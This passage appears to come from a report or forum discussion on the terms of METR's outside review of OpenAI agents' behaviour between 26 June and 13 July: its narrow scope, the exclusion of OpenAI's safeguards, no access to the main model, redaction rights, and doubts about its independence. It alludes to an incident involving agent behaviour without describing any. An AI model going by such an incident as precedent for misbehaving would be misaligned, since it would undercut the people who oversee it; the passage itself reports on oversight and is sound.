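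Nearly all the public information about who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes from the company itself. Its agreement with METR covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. METR could not run the main model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without acknowledgement. METR also admits that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its conclusions. Several commenters on the forum argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent.
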